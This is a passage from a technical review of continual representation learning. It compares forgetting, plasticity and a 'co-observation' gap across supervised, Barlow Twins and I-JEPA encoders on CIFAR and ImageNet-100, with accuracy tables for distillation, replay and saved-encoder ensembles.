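| Barlow Twins | PFR | 78.8% | 57.2% | 46.0% | 61.1% |
| SimCLR | CaSSLe | 80.6% | 55.9% | 48.2% | 59.3% |
| SimCLR | PFR | 79.2% | 53.8% | 49.4% | 57.7% |

On ImageNet-100, LwF raised plain supervised training by 26.6 points, while CaSSLe raised Barlow Twins by 7.9. Supervised training went from almost 17 points behind Barlow Twins to two points ahead. It also overtook Barlow Twins on both CIFAR-100 sequences. With CaSSLe, SupCon rose 12.8 points from 57.6% and had the highest score on ImageNet-100.

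CIFAR-10 is again the exception. Plain supervised training improved by about 11 points with PFR but still finished ten points behind Barlow Twins with CaSSLe. Distillation can only preserve what an encoder has learned, and an encoder learns little when each task has two classes.

The 26.6-point gain probably overstates how much LwF reduced forgetting, because k-NN underestimates what unprotected supervised encoders retain. Fini et al. got 63.1% on this sequence with a linear probe on the unprotected encoder, and Davari et al. found that LwF raised linear-probe accuracy on the first CIFAR-100 task by only about five points. LwF may therefore partly be rearranging the same information into a form that k-NN can use. Some of the gain still seems real, because LwF's 67.0% under k-NN is higher than the unprotected encoder's 63.1% under a linear probe, which usually gives higher scores than k-NN.

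Protection also makes the projector less important. The projector's gains of 17 points on five-task CIFAR-100 and 22 on ImageNet-100 shrank to 0.3 and 0.2 when PFR was applied to both encoders. It still added about two points on 20-task CIFAR-100 and five on CIFAR-10. The projector and PFR may be correcting the same problem, since both leave the encoder with features that the current task doesn't require.

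LwF combined poorly with the projector, lowering the encoder's accuracy by 3.2 points on five-task CIFAR-100 and by 2.0 on ImageNet-100. This may be because LwF's penalty acts on class scores, which are computed after the projector, so the projector can help reproduce the old scores even as the encoder's features change.

Marczak and colleagues also tested their ImageNet-100 encoders on eight other datasets, where plain supervised training did not overtake Barlow Twins on average. LwF raised the supervised average from 23.3% to 39.8%, and CaSSLe raised the Barlow Twins average from 36.1% to 41.7%. The supervised encoder was better on pets (57.8% against 48.5%), birds and aircraft. Barlow Twins was better on the other five, with its largest lead on textures (56.4% against 46.6%). Supervised training with both a projector and PFR had the highest average, 44.4%, though Barlow Twins with CaSSLe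 beat it on food and textures.

Labels therefore help most clearly when the test classes are the same as the training classes. On unfamiliar data, protected self-supervised training does slightly better than protected plain supervised training, and worse by a similar margin than supervised training with a projector.

### An encoder that forgets nothing

Protection methods are imperfect, so a gap that remains after CaSSLe or LwF could still come from forgetting that the method failed to prevent. Hess and colleagues avoided this problem in August 2026 with their ensemble of saved encoders. The table gives linear-probe accuracy for their four set-ups after the last of four random chunks, averaged over three runs, or six for I-JEPA. All the encoders started from random weights.

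| Set-up | Supervised, CIFAR-100 | Supervised, ImageNet-100 | Barlow Twins, ImageNet-100 | I-JEPA, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 64.6% | 78.3% | 69.3% | 53.8% |
| Ensemble of saved encoders | 70.4% | 80.6% | 71.3% | 59.8% |
| Incremental joint training | 74.3% | 82.8% | 73.5% | 62.6% |
| Joint training from scratch | 75.2% | 83.7% | 76.4% | 69.4% |

On ImageNet-100, forgetting (the step from the first row to the second) lowered accuracy by 2.3 points for supervised training and 2.0 for Barlow Twins, so the self-supervised encoder had almost no advantage with the same network and chunks. I-JEPA lost 6.0 points. Its accuracy fell with every chunk, from 55.9% after the first to 53.8% after the last, while the other two encoders ended higher than they began. Its transformer architecture may be partly responsible, but I-JEPA is at least a counterexample to the idea that any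 objective without labels resists forgetting.

The ensemble still trailed incremental joint training in all four columns, by 3.9 points for supervised training on CIFAR-100 and by 2.2 to 2.8 on ImageNet-100. Hess and colleagues call this gap the *co-observation effect* and attribute it to never training on the chunks together. For supervised training and Barlow Twins on ImageNet-100, the gap was about as large as the loss from forgetting. It was nearly the same size for both, so it gives neither kind of training an advantage.

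The plasticity gap, which is the difference between the last two rows, was 0.9 points for supervised training on either dataset, 2.9 for Barlow Twins and almost seven for I-JEPA. Lost plasticity may not be the only cause. An incrementally trained network sees the fourth chunk only during the last quarter of its updates, while a network trained from scratch on everything sees it throughout. This shorter exposure should hurt self-supervised methods more because their training schedules are long.

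### Replay and distillation against the ensemble

If co-observation matters, replay should have a benefit that distillation lacks, because only replay puts old and new images in the same batch. Hess and colleagues stored 1,250, 6,250 or 12,500 images from each earlier ImageNet-100 chunk. These buffers held about 3%, 15% or 30% of the whole dataset by the last chunk. They kept the number of weight updates fixed, as before.

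| ImageNet-100, after the fourth chunk | Supervised | Barlow Twins | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, 3% | 79.4% | 69.7% | 54.8% |
| Replay, 15% | 80.6% | 71.6% | 56.6% |
| Replay, 30% | 81.3% | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Distillation | 79.9% (LwF) | 72.1% (CaSSLe) | not run |

The smallest buffer fell short of the ensemble for all three objectives. Hess and colleagues write that a 15% buffer was enough to match it, which is true of supervised training and Barlow Twins, but I-JEPA was still more than three points below its ensemble. They also write that the 30% buffer closed half of the remaining gap to incremental joint training. By their figures, it closed about a third of the gap for supervised training, three-fifths for Barlow Twins and a seventh for I-JEPA. For I-JEPA, its margin over the ensemble is smaller than the standard error.

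Their interpretation is that replay both prevents forgetting and lets the encoder learn from old and new images together, while distillation only prevents forgetting. LwF's result fits this, since it ended slightly below the ensemble. CaSSLe's result fits less well. It beat the Barlow Twins ensemble by 0.8 points without storing any old images, so beating the ensemble doesn't prove that an encoder benefited from seeing the chunks together. A network that retains more may learn the next chunk better, which could also explain part of replay's 1.3-point lead.

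Hess and colleagues tested this possibility by building a second ensemble from encoders trained with LwF or CaSSLe. These encoders had forgotten less, so each should have started the next chunk from better weights. The LwF ensemble did no better than the original, and the CaSSLe ensemble did slightly better. Both stayed well below incremental joint training, which is the strongest evidence that forgetting alone doesn't explain the remaining gap.

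### Other controls, and what they leave open

Using PCA to reduce the ensemble's features to the size of one encoder's changed the supervised scores by less than 0.2 points, raised Barlow Twins by 0.3 and lowered I-JEPA by 1.0. The same step hurt Barlow Twins badly in the earlier 19-encoder experiment, probably because features from 19 encoders are harder to compress than features from four. Correcting for size can't remove the gap to incremental joint training.

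To check that the ensemble forgets nothing, they probed it on the training images of each chunk. Accuracy on a chunk never fell after the encoder had trained on it. They also repeated the supervised ImageNet-100 experiment with eight and twelve chunks, keeping total updates fixed, and the gap between the ensemble and incremental joint training persisted. They did not test a self-supervised encoder on these longer sequences.

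The probe tested the classes whose labels the supervised encoder had trained on, which gives that encoder an advantage in absolute accuracy. This matters less for the gaps, because each gap compares encoders trained with the same objective.

Hess and colleagues expect forgetting to dominate when a large pre-trained model is adjusted only slightly, because the model learns too little from the new data for joint training to add much. They expect co-observation to matter more in continual pre-training, where the new data is supposed to improve the whole encoder. They don't claim that co-observation usually matters as much as forgetting. Their networks were small by current standards, and they leave open whether joint training would matter more or less for models with billions of weights.
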